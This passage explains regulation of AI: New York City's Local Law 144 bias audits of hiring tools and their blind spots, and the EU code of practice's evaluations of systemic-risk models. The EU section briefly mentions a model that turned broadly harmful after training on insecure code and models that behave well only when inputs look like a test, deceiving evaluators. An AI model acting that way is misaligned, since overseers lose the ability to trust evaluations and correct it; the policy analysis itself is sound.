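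### New York's audits of hiring tools

Some laws require checks on a system's outputs without regulating its training data. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first in the nation to regulate automated hiring tools. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

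The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, or how often it gives them high scores. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75 (30 divided by 40), but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio that the tool must meet.

The audit can expose a shortcut that disadvantages one of the groups it compares, even if nobody knows which cue is responsible. But because it doesn't measure how well the selected people do the job, it can't show whether a disparity comes from a shortcut or a real difference in qualifications, and a tool that picked applicants at random would get an excellent result.

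It also misses cues that are equally common in every group. Suppose half of the men and half of the women use a certain CV template, and a tool selects 60% of applicants who use it and 20% of the rest. The tool selects 40% of each sex, so the impact ratio is 1.0 even though the tool is choosing by template.

Compliance is hard to judge from outside. An employer that has published no audit may be breaking the law, or may have decided that its tool plays too small a part in hiring to be covered. Enforcement may become stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the city's consumer and worker protection agency, which enforces the law, to become more aggressive in general.

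### Evaluations of the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a chapter on models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Developers who sign it agree to evaluate these models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Marino and colleagues note that the first draft also listed large-scale discrimination.

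The evaluations cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. They include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and developers usually have to involve outside evaluators. Nothing in Articles 9 to 15 comes as close to an express duty to look for a wrong objective that nobody has already identified. Such testing could plausibly have caught the model that learned to give harmful answers on many topics after being trained on insecure code, since ordinary questions were enough to reveal the problem.

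Testing is much less likely to catch a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. The code asks developers to guard against models that deceive their evaluators, but no one can reliably rule out such deception.

Evidence on compliance has had little time to build up, because enforcement of the rules for these models began only in August 2026. Signing the code gives developers less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament explains that only harmonised standards create a presumption of compliance, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

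The evaluations would not normally cover a shortcut in a hiring tool built on one of these models, because rejecting good applicants is not one of the four risks. The evaluators also test the general-purpose model, not the tool that another company makes from it. The tool's provider is still responsible for finding the shortcut and, under the current rules, also assesses its own work.
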